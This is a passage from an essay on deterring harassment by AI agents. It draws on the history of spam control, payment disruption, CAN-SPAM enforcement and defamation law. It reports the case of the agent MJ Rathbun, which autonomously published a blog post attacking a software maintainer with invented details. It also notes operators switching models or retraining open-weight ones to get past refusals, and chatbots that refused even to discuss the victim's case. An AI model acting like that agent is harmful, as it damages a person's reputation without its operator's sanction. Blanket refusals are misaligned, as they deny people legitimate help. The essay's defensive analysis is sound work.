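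A well-designed credential does not reveal a name, and DiResta argues that activists under authoritarian governments need this protection. But a limit of one account per site would still remove some of the privacy people have now. They could no longer post about their work under one name and their illness under another, and a target of harassment could not start again under a name the harassers don't know. Once the system exists, governments may also demand that it reveal more. Some digital ID systems have already expanded well beyond their original purpose.

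The objection that credentials can be rented matters most for deterrence, because the rental price is what an attacker has to pay. The other objections concern harm to everyone else. They seem strong enough to rule out requiring a credential for all posting, but weaker against using one to lift a limit on new accounts.

### A swarm of accounts and a single post

Rate limits are most useful against a swarm, meaning hundreds of accounts that one person controls. With the five-token bucket, an account can publish six posts in its first hour, so a 500-post campaign needs 84 accounts to finish within the hour. At ten cents each, those accounts cost $8.40. If new accounts could post only once a day, the campaign would need 500 accounts, costing $50, to finish in a day. That is still cheap, but a platform can notice 500 new accounts all writing about the same person much more easily than one busy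 account.

A platform can also limit the posts that mention any one person. Suppose accounts less than a month old could together make at most ten such posts an hour. The swarm's 500 posts would then take about two days to appear, however many new accounts the attacker bought. The attacker could use up the allowance and so keep out sincere newcomers, but that may be acceptable for a few days. GitHub projects can switch on a similar emergency measure, temporary interaction limits, when they need a break from certain users.

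Neither kind of limit works well against a crowd of real people who each post once from an old account. If a limit on mentions of one person covered every account, it could also protect a politician from criticism.

Rate limits can't stop a single harmful post, because any limit that lets people post allows at least one. MJ Rathbun needed one pull request to start the quarrel and one blog post to attack Shambaugh. Requiring a personhood credential would not have prevented this if the operator had given the agent theirs, and a lasting ban would have come after the damage. The agent also published on its own website, where no forum's limit applied. If it had attacked a hundred people with one post each, a limit on mentions of any one person would not have stopped it. A limit per account would have slowed it down, but 20 new accounts with five tokens each could have published all hundred posts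 at once, for $2.

A forwarding cap can still affect a single post, because it limits how much readers can forward it. It might have given Shambaugh a few more hours before the attack spread, but only on services with a cap. Anyone could still have posted the link on a public forum, where one copy can reach thousands of people.

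## What did reduce spam: filters, sender reputation and cutting off payment

Sending an email still costs almost nothing, yet spam has become a minor nuisance for most people. Mail companies achieved this mainly by keeping spam away from readers, without charging people whose email passes the filter. In terms of the decision rule, a filter lowers the value of each message instead of raising the sender's cost, as a charge would. Sextortion spam, for example, earned about $1,182 per million emails and cost about $100 per million to send. If better filters had stopped 95% of the emails that were getting through, the spammers would have earned only about $59 per million and lost money.

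### The layers of filtering

The simplest layer is a blocklist, a list of network addresses known to send spam. When a computer connects to deliver an email, the mail server looks up the computer's address and can refuse the email without reading it. Liu and Camp point out that early blocklists blocked innocent people who shared a network with a spammer. Blocklists also miss spam from newly hijacked computers, whose addresses are not listed yet.

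Content filters examine the email itself. A common kind learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. In an invented example, half of all email is spam, and the word "pills" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate email. An email containing "pills" is then 50 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If it also names the recipient's employer, which happens in 0.1% of spam and 2% of legitimate email, the filter divides those odds by 20. The odds are then 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance of spam. This calculation treats the two clues as independent. Real filters combine many more clues.

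Filters also need to know who really sent an email, because spammers forge addresses. Three checks help with this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publish a list of servers that may send its email.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which the recipient's server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets its owner specify what to do with email that fails.

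A spammer can pass all three checks with their own domain, so passing does not mean anybody wants the email. But the checks let a mail company judge each domain on its own record.

Reputation scores summarise that record. Liu and Camp describe reputation systems, most of which average past reports about a domain, a network address or an email account. Having no record was also informative, because nearly all email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. A good reputation works rather like a bond, because it takes time to earn and the sender loses it by sending spam.

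Spammers respond by sending their messages through companies with good reputations. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found them registering on OpenAI's platform, typing a scam message into the field for their organisation's name, and inviting victims to join. OpenAI's servers then emailed the scam message in the invitation. Spammers used Google Forms in a similar way, and most filters accepted the resulting emails because they came from Google.

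The newest defense is a set of rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes Gmail's rules, which since February 2024 have applied to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC and let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. They should keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%. If the share exceeds 0.3%, they can't get Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that level for seven days. Since November 2025, Google has rejected more of the email that breaks its rules.

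Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. These figures show that Google can change how people send email, but not how much spam disappeared, because some spammers may have started authenticating their messages. Hashcash and electronic postage needed almost every mail company to take part, whereas Google could act alone because few bulk senders could do without their Gmail recipients.

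### How much spam people send and receive

The table shows the percentage of all email that was spam. The 2004 figure is from the filtering company Brightmail, cited by Laurie and Clayton. The rest are from Kaspersky. The 2009 peak is from *Spam in 2011* (2012), the next three figures from *Spam Evolution 2012*, and the last two from its report on 2025.

| Year | Spam as a share of all email | Spam emails per 100 legitimate ones |
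|---|---|---|
| 2004 (June) | 65% | 186 |
| 2009 | 85.2% | 576 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 408 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 258 |
| 2024 | 47.3% | 90 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 82 |

The share rose again towards the end of 2025, reaching 52.9% in November.

A modest fall in the share can mean a large fall in volume. Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* reports that the security company Symantec detected 230 billion spam emails a day in July 2010, which was 90% of all email. The share later fell to 70.5%. If people were still sending the same amount of legitimate email, spam had fallen to about 61 billion a day, or by almost three-quarters. (Symantec and Kaspersky see different samples of the world's email, so their percentages don't match.)

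The amount of spam that reaches people has fallen much further. Laurie and Clayton estimated that in June 2004 the average user received about 45 legitimate emails and 80 spam emails a day before filtering. The best filters already let through only about 6 spam emails per 100 legitimate ones, which would be fewer than three a day for the average user, so they removed about 97% of spam.

According to Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At spam's 2025 share of email, that would let through less than one spam email per thousand legitimate ones, compared with 60 per thousand in 2004. On these figures, spam in the inbox fell by a factor of about 70. Reduced sending accounts for a factor of just over two, and better filtering for the rest. The comparison is rough because Google is describing its own product and Gmail may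 not receive the same mix of email as Kaspersky's customers.

Filters may also explain part of the drop in sending. Kaspersky's *Spam in 2012* (2013) calls them the main reason, because by then almost every email system had one, including the free ones. Kaspersky sells filters, but its explanation fits the decision rule. The explanation does not account for the growth of spam for five years after 2004. Spammers with nearly free botnets may at first have made up for lost readers by sending more. The decline after 2009 also coincided with action against botnets and spammers' payments, and anti-spam laws may have contributed.

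Dangerous emails have not declined along with spam. Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

### Disconnecting McColo

Opponents of spam have also tried to take away the services spammers depend on. The best-known case is McColo, a hosting company in California whose customers included fake pharmacies and people running botnets. Complaints to the company achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off.

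When McColo was shut down, six major botnets lost contact with their controllers (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hijacked computers were still infected, but nobody could tell them what to send. Some reports put spam at a third of its previous level.

Google, which filtered email for businesses, recorded a 70% drop in spam, but the drop did not last. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, reports that volumes had since risen by 156%, which would put them at about 77% of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that they were fully back by the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection.

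Spammers recovered from later disconnections even faster. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), they took less than a month to recover after the provider 3FN was disconnected, and two days after Real Host was. Campaigns against individual botnets in early 2010 also made little difference, which Google took as a sign that spammers could easily buy, rent or build another.

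Even while the drop lasted, readers gained less than they would appear to from the headline figures. Clayton examined email arriving at a British internet provider and found that much of the missing spam was the kind that simple checks already caught. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected 900,000 emails because they were addressed to people who did not exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam.

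### Cutting off the banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. From August to October 2010 they collected almost a billion links from spam and had software visit the websites. They sorted the sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software by the business behind them, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled each step of a sale.

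A single sale could involve many suppliers. For one order, a botnet called Grum sent a Viagra advertisement with a link to a Russian domain. A computer in China looked up the domain's address, which led to a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

Levchenko and colleagues examined how many alternatives spammers had for each supplier and how hard it would be to switch. Domains cost less than $1 each in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily have moved to another registrar. Banks were harder to replace, because opening a new account to accept cards took days or weeks and few banks wanted such customers. Three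 banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

Others soon tested whether this was a real weakness. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and the makers of the copied products began using test purchases to find out which bank was collecting the money. They then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. Over two years, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programs, the businesses that run such shops and pay spammers a commission. After a complaint, the payment account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same program, depending on whether the account had disappeared after a complaint or without one.

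| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a program to change banks but rarely stopped its sales. Changing banks could still be very expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's income for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. A test purchase cost defenders a few tens of dollars, far less than a seller could lose.

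After a complaint, the next purchase failed in 6 of 16 cases for pirated software but only 4 of 32 for drugs. McCoy and colleagues think complaints worked better against software because that campaign targeted every program and pursued each new account a program opened. One forum member wrote that all the software programs had closed. In March 2012, a spammer working for drug sellers complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

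The surviving sellers found ways around the complaints, though these often hurt their business. Some demanded photo ID from new customers to keep investigators out, and one spammer then reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised what they were selling. The share of drug transactions with the wrong category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some switched to PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success.

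McCoy and colleagues tracked sales and bank accounts, not email, so their study cannot show how much of the decline in spam the complaints caused.

### What legitimate senders lose

Every filter loses some legitimate email, and the sender may never find out that a message went to a spam folder. Google says retailers, nonprofits and groups across the political spectrum ask how its filters treat their bulk email.

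Bulk senders also have to do more work, though this costs them much less than postage would. Google charges nothing, but somebody has to set up authentication and keep complaints low. If a daily newsletter reached the inboxes of 5,000 Gmail users, 15 complaints in a day would bring it to the 0.3% limit. A small group of opponents could subscribe and make that many complaints on purpose.

This has given the largest mail companies a lot of power. Google sets the limits, decides who has broken them and can change them at any time. It permanently treats anyone who sends 5,000 messages in a single day as a bulk sender. A sender who dislikes these rules cannot go to a competitor, because only Google can deliver email to a Gmail address.

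### Filtering an attack on one person

Filters can catch spam partly because spammers send similar messages to millions of people, so the first few reports help protect everyone else. An advertisement also needs a link or some other way to buy. MJ Rathbun's attack was a single text about one person and sold nothing. Language models can write such texts fluently, with different wording each time.

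A filter could use a language model to recognise hostile posts about named people. But the text alone rarely shows whether an accusation is true, and most criticism of named people is legitimate.

Attacks are also much rarer than spam, which makes them more expensive to find with a filter. A filter might catch 95% of what it should and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. If 45% of a million emails are spam, it flags 433,000, and almost 99% of those are spam. If only one in 10,000 of a million forum posts is an attack, the same filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 innocent posts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged posts are attacks. If human moderators spent 15 minutes on each flagged post at a dollar a minute, the review would cost about $1,600 for every attack found.

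Moderators can still use clues about the sender, such as an account's age, its past posts and whether it is active day and night, as MJ Rathbun's was. They can also look for many accounts writing about the same person at once. These clues are much weaker when an established account publishes one hostile post.

People who receive spam usually want to get rid of it, and a filter on the target's inbox could stop private threats in the same way. But hiding a public attack from the target doesn't hide it from other readers, who may be curious to see it.

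### Demotion and removal

Web hosts, search engines and chatbots could help keep an attack from reaching those readers. Levchenko and colleagues' test, how easily the other side can find a replacement, suggests that search engines and chatbots matter more than hosts. Hosts are easy to replace. If GitHub had removed MJ Rathbun's blog, the operator could have put the same text on another free site within minutes. There are far fewer popular search engines and chatbots, and an attacker can't easily reach their users in another way.

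Removal can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of its actions would remain.

Demotion means ranking a page so low in search results that few people find it. Like a spam filter, it makes an attack less valuable to the attacker. Suppose an attack is worth $50 to someone with a grudge, and that this value is proportional to the number of readers. The attack costs $1.70 to make in the middle case, so demotion would have to remove about 97% of the readers before the attack was worth less than it cost. The best spam filters blocked about that share of spam in 2004, but they checked every incoming email, whereas a search engine affects only the people who use it to find the page.

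In Shambaugh's case, many of the readers who sided with the agent seem to have followed direct links, so demotion in search results would not have affected them. It would help more when an employer searches for someone's name months later.

A search engine could rank new, anonymous sites low whenever someone searches for a private person's name, without having to decide whether an attack is true. But the same rule would bury a tenant's honest account of an abusive landlord if it appeared on a new, anonymous blog. The rule might also miss an attack on a well-known site, because the attack would benefit from the site's reputation just as a scam benefits from arriving through Google's servers.

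A chatbot could decline to repeat an accusation against a private person unless an independent source supports it. This might have kept the invented details about Shambaugh out of its answers. A campaign of 500 posts could get around the rule by appearing to come from independent sources. Refusing to discuss the person at all is a poor solution because it also hides their defence. Several chatbots did this when Shambaugh asked about his own case.

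### Model providers as a point of control

The companies that provide language models look a little like the banks that handled spammers' payments, because every agent needs a model and a handful of companies supply the best ones. These companies can train their models to refuse to write attacks, look for customers who use the models to harass people, and close those customers' accounts.

This should work best against negligence. MJ Rathbun's operator says they never wanted an attack, so if the model had refused to write one, they would have had no reason to try another model. The agent's instructions contained no tricks for bypassing safety training, so somewhat stricter training might have been enough.

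A determined attacker can switch between AI companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If one company's model collects facts about a programmer and another's turns them into a critical post, each request could have come from a journalist. The companies could warn each other about suspicious customers, much as mail companies share blocklists, but they would have to share information about what people write in private.

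Open-weight models are even harder to control. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they ask for or cut them off. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but other people can retrain it to comply.

Almost any recent model can write a 1,100-word smear, so an attacker doesn't need the best one either. The cheap case in the earlier estimate used a small model and cost less than a cent. Sellers, by contrast, needed Visa or Mastercard because only those two networks reached most Western customers.

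Refusals could still deter some people by adding a fixed cost. If installing an open-weight model takes an hour that someone values at $60, a single attack worth $50 to them is no longer worthwhile. But installation adds no cost for someone who already has such a model, and only 60 cents per attack for someone planning a hundred.

### Payments for harassment and extortion

Most harassment involves no sale, so there is no payment to block. Extortion does involve a payment, but a frightened victim can't choose whom to pay, whereas a person who wants cheap software can go to another seller if one accepts only Bitcoin. Sextortion spammers collected their money in Bitcoin, even though it had apparently failed for the software sellers.

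Kaspersky found that in 2025 extortionists had begun putting payment addresses in QR codes instead of in the text, where a filter could find them. Many victims have to buy cryptocurrency from an exchange to pay, and the exchange could delay payments to addresses that others have reported. Delays would have worked better against the sextortion spammers, who reused their addresses, than against someone who creates a new one for each victim.

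Harassment for hire may be more vulnerable to payment disruption. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) analysed the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. People who pay for swatting might react the same way, although Bitcoin has become easier to use since the study's data ended in 2016. Vendors who sell fake accounts to campaign organisers also depend on regular sales, so test purchases and complaints might work against those who accept cards.

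But AI agents make hired help less necessary. Someone who can generate an attack for 70 cents pays only the model provider, and with an open-weight model they don't have to pay anyone.

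## Making the operator pay afterwards: traceability and legal liability

If nobody stops an attack from appearing, a court may still make the operator pay for it, and an operator who expects that will count it as a cost. In the decision rule, the imposed cost is then

*t* = *i* × *w* × *s*

where:

- *i* is the chance that somebody identifies the operator.
- *w* is the chance that a case against an identified operator follows and succeeds.
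- *s* is what the operator then actually loses, which may be much less than the court awards.

Suppose a court would award $100,000 for an attack, but the operator owns only $10,000 that the court can take. Suppose also that targets identify one operator in 100, and that only one in 20 of those loses a case, because lawsuits are expensive and most targets give up. The expected penalty is then 0.01 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $5, far less than the $48.30 needed to deter someone with a grudge.

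Raising the award to $10 million would change nothing, because the operator would still have only $10,000. If targets could identify one operator in ten, the expected penalty would be $50, which is just enough to deter the operator. A richer operator who could pay the full $100,000 would face the same expected penalty without any improvement in identification. These odds are invented, but criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

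The main advantage of liability over an entry charge is that people who do no harm usually pay nothing. A forum member who wrote 1,000 harmless posts would owe $48,300 under an entry charge of $48.30 per post, but no penalties under liability. However, someone sued without good reason may still spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act did

Anti-spam law is a good test of this approach because it threatened anonymous senders with very large penalties. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 took effect on 1 January 2004. It allows unsolicited advertising by email but requires honest routing information and subject lines, a physical address and a way to opt out. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue senders who break these rules, but ordinary recipients can't.

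The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 for each unlawful email. U.S. law also lets an internet provider claim up to $100 for each message with false routing information. Pharmacy spam sent by the Storm botnet earned $3.93 per million emails, so it would have been unprofitable if the spammers had expected to pay a $100 penalty on one email in every 25 million.

Companies did win enormous judgments against spammers. In March and April 2008, a Canadian, Adam Guerbuez, sent 4,366,386 spam messages to Facebook users. *Canadian Man Ordered To Pay $873 Million In Fines For Spam* (Turley, 2010) reports that a California court ordered him to pay $100 in damages and another $100 in punitive damages for each message. Scientific American's *Smut spammer ordered to pay Facebook record $873 million* reports that Facebook's own security director thought it unlikely that he could or would pay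 the whole sum. Guerbuez declared bankruptcy and, according to SC Media, expected Facebook to get only a portion. Nobody seems to have published the amount it received.

Sanford Wallace's company sent as many as 30 million junk emails a day in the 1990s. In May 2008, MySpace won a $230 million judgment against him and a partner, according to AP (2009). The judgment evidently did not deter him, since his later indictment, as reported by Fortune (2016), alleged that he was breaking into Facebook accounts to send spam from that November. Facebook won $711 million in October 2009, but Wallace had already declared bankruptcy, and SC Media's *Facebook wins $711 million in damages against spam king* reports that Facebook did not expect to recover most of it.

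Wallace went to prison in 2016, more than seven years after the Facebook spam. The court sentenced him to 30 months and ordered him to pay $310,628.55 in restitution, according to Moscaritolo's *Facebook 'Spam King' Sentenced to More Than 2 Years in Prison*. The restitution was about one three-thousandth of the two civil awards combined. It came to 1.2 cents for each of the 27 million messages he admitted sending, still about 2,900 times what one of Storm's pharmacy emails earned.

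### Why so few spammers paid

By the end of 2005, all the bodies that could sue had brought just over 50 cases in total, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). A 2004 FTC report to Congress explains why bringing a case was difficult. Industry experts estimated that as much as 90% of spam was untraceable. A single case could take dozens of subpoenas to internet and hosting companies, while investigators of telephone fraud often needed one or none.

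Investigators did better when they traced the money from the advertised product back to the sender. The FTC noted that this fails for pranks and other spam that sells nothing, and it would fail for MJ Rathbun's attack for the same reason.

After identifying a spammer, the FTC still had to prove how much that person knew, and the people involved took care to leave little evidence of it. Many also had few assets or had hidden them. According to the FTC's summary, the commission considered paying informants and thought it might take $100,000 to $250,000 to persuade a spammer's associates to come forward. A hobbyist who runs an agent alone may have no associates who could inform.

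### What the law changed

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 2,071,965 spam emails that an archive had collected through bait addresses between 1998 and 2008. The Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on how much of it came from the United States. Compliance with two of the three rules tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell.

A later study, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), compared 5.5 million spam emails with monthly news reports of enforcement. Less spam arrived in months that followed more trials and convictions, and when spammers spent more total days in detention. Fines had no apparent effect. There was also more spam when there were more news stories about detentions, perhaps because the detentions were so short that the punishment looked trivial.

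Kigerl suggests that fines failed because spammers were rich enough to pay them. The two bankruptcies suggest that some didn't pay. Prison, unlike a fine, can punish someone who has no money. But these are correlations from years when filters were also improving and defenders were disconnecting botnets. With this many measures, some of the correlations could also have arisen by chance.

The CAN-SPAM Act worked much better on companies that were easy to find. Before the Act, 66% of opt-out links in commercial email did not work, while a 2005 study of online retailers found that 89% honoured opt-out requests, according to Chief Marketer's *FTC*. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement because they cover different senders. The security company MX Logic never found more than 7% of all spam complying with the Act, and in 2006 the figure stayed below 1%, according to InformationWeek's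 *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

An agent's operator could belong to either group. A software company whose agent insults a customer is in much the same position as the retailers. MJ Rathbun's operator, who is still anonymous, is closer to the spammers.

### Who published a text that nobody read

Even if the operator is found, they may not be liable. The rules below are American unless another country is named. No court seems to have applied them yet to an operator whose agent published an attack on its own.

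The agent can't be the defendant, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The operator is the obvious alternative, but a defendant in a defamation case must have "published" the statement, meaning communicated it to someone other than its subject. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person can do this intentionally or negligently. An operator who gives an agent a blog and tells it not to ask before replying has therefore arguably published its posts, even without reading them.

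Under the Restatement, people who knowingly leave a defamatory text on property they control can also be liable. In the classic case, a tavern failed to remove graffiti about a woman from a toilet wall. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reactions and left the post online, so this argument could apply regardless of who wrote it. But a court would have to accept that a blog is like a wall, and there would have to be proof that the operator knew what the post contained.

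### What the operator has to have known

What a target must prove about the operator's state of mind in a defamation case depends on who the target is. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court introduced this rule in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) and later held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth. An operator who never reads the agent's posts has no such doubts. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but ordinary carelessness cannot, so these targets are unlikely to win against an operator who was only careless.

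Under rules that grew out of Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), private people suing for defamation usually need to prove only negligence, so running an agent carelessly could be enough. The court would ask what a reasonable operator would have done, such as approving any post that names a person. In the scenario Shambaugh considers among the most likely, the attack was a predictable result of a combative personality file and the operator's "negligence / apathy". The operator's lawyer would reply that the file also forbade being an asshole, and that nobody expects a program for fixing bugs to write about a maintainer's insecurities. That argument weakens with each publicised case, because later operators can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

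Shambaugh could face two other obstacles. A court might treat him as a public figure for the purposes of this dispute, because he maintains such a widely used library, and require him to prove actual malice. Even if it treats him as a private person, he would generally have to show actual injury if he proves only negligence and the matter is of public concern. Shambaugh thinks his quick reply has protected his reputation so far, and if it has, his damages would be smaller.

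Harassment law is usually harder to apply to a careless operator. The US federal stalking statute requires a course of conduct and an intent such as to harass or intimidate. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also covers people who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment. But it still requires conduct on at least two occasions, and the court would have to treat the agent's conduct as the operator's own.

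### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, comes from a bill called AB 316 and covers operators as well as the companies that make models.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. As an example of an attempt, it cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

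The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified this. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The target of the harassment still has to prove every element of the case.

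If California law applied, MJ Rathbun's operator could not win just by arguing that the agent had acted alone. They could still argue that a careful person would not have foreseen the attack, which may be the most important question in a negligence case.

### Court decisions on false statements by AI

The decisions so far concern chatbots and search summaries. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that radio host Mark Walters faced an accusation of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe or publish it. The court found that OpenAI had not been negligent, partly because it warned users about errors, and that Walters had suffered no damage. Readers of an agent's blog may see no such warning, and some will believe it.

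Google has done less well, failing on 24 July 2026 to get a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck thrown out (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who is right. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory of actual malice, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated Google. This output seems weak evidence of what anybody at Google knew, because a model that invents facts about Starbuck can also invent facts about Google.

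A Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a person who publishes a model's output under their own name would find it hard to blame the model. But Google and OpenAI were easy to identify, so these cases don't help a target who doesn't know whom to sue.

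### The immunity of hosting platforms

A target who can't find the operator might try to sue the website that hosts the attack instead. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually prevents this, because courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an appeals court applied this rule even though the company had received complaints about the posts. GitHub would therefore probably not be liable for MJ Rathbun's blog. The law also protects users, such as people who merely shared the link.

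Section 230 should not protect the operator, because it covers only information from "another" provider, and anyone even partly responsible for creating the information counts as a provider. An operator could argue that the company behind the language model was that other provider, but an operator who wrote the agent's personality file and told it to blog seems at least partly responsible. Whether the model company itself has immunity is unsettled. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have both argued that it does not cover AI-generated text.

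The EU gives hosts less protection. Under its Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly. This makes removal more likely but does not penalize the agent's operator. The rule also gives hosts a reason to remove lawful criticism whenever somebody complains.

### Proposals for making operators traceable

Because the expected penalty depends heavily on identification, Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, make their ownership traceable and require platforms to enforce both. Others have developed parts of this proposal in more detail.

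In 2024, the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers that could lead back to the people responsible for them. New Public, a nonprofit that studies online communities, has a similar idea, described by DiResta as "principal chains" that make an agent's ownership clear. DiResta adds that an agent could prove it acts for someone who controls a particular device, and that the person could revoke the agent's authority if they lost the device.

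The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, set up a group in 2025 to work on cryptographic signatures that let a website check which company's bot is visiting. The signature identifies the company that runs the service, so a target of harassment would still need that company to reveal its customer. The draft registries for agents on Ethereum are voluntary and identify an account, which need not have a real name attached.

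**Operator registration.** A government could require operators to register before they put an agent online, as owners must with cars. No legislature seems to have done this for ordinary agents. Internet domain registration is a discouraging precedent. In 2005 the FTC complained that spammers gave false details and registrars failed to check them.

A California law passed in 2018 has, since 2019, required bots to identify themselves if they mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. DiResta found no reported case of anyone enforcing it. The law would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an agent and he needed to know who was running it.

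Chan and colleagues also proposed **activity logs**, which record what agents do. Logs could show whether an operator ordered an attack, which would help settle who was at fault. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but that category doesn't include a hobbyist's coding agent. Model companies keep some records, though in MJ Rathbun's case a court might need to combine records from several companies before anyone deletes them.

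GitHub's terms require a human to accept responsibility for an automated account, but that person has to supply only a valid email address. The law in England and Wales gives websites a reason to obtain a name. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it follows a set procedure when someone complains about an anonymous post. It must ask the author for a name and postal address, and remove the post if the author does not supply them. The website passes these details to the target only if the author agrees or a court orders it.

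This would suit an attack like MJ Rathbun's fairly well, since nobody has to register in advance and a negligent operator would either come forward or lose the post. However, an agent could make up a name and address, and an honest critic who missed the email would also lose their post.

### Which operators would escape

Malicious operators would not register, or would register under someone else's name. They would not need permission to run an agent, because OpenClaw is free software, and anyone who can edit the code can remove an identifier or switch off a log. If the agent runs on an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no company with records to subpoena.

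Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but an agent can pretend to be a person. To stop that, a site would also have to check its human visitors, for example with personhood credentials, which would burden everyone. Even then, an attacker could publish on a host in another country.

Liability is more promising against negligent operators, because they have less reason to hide. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's posts is defamatory. If half of such operators were identifiable, and one in 20 of those lost a case and paid $10,000, the expected penalty would be 25 cents per post. That is less than the cost of having the operator read each post, if reading one takes a minute and a minute of the operator's time is worth $1. But if only one post in 20 names a person, and all the risk lies in those posts, the expected penalty for each of them is $5. The operator would then have good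 reason to make the agent ask before publishing anything about a named person, which might have prevented the attack on Shambaugh.

Liability deters operators only if they know about the risk before they start. A warning during installation, or when someone gives an agent a public account, might deter them more than a larger damages award they have never heard of.

### The danger of unmasking anonymous speakers

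Any system that helps Shambaugh find his attacker could also help an employer find a whistleblower. South Korea ran into some of the risks after it began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities in 2007. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no significant fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

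A safer arrangement is to keep the operator's identity sealed until a court orders its release. American courts already make this decision when someone sues an anonymous author and asks a website for the author's name. Under Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey case that many other courts have followed, the plaintiff must try to notify the author, quote the exact statements it is suing over and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the author's right to speak anonymously. These requirements make it harder for a company to use a weak lawsuit to learn a critic's name.

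They also protect some attackers. Shambaugh would have had to show that the invented details in MJ Rathbun's post were both false and damaging. He would also have had to pay a lawyer before knowing whether the operator had any money or lived in a country that would enforce an American judgment. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt. If he had published them, people could have mistakenly targeted someone with no connection to the agent.
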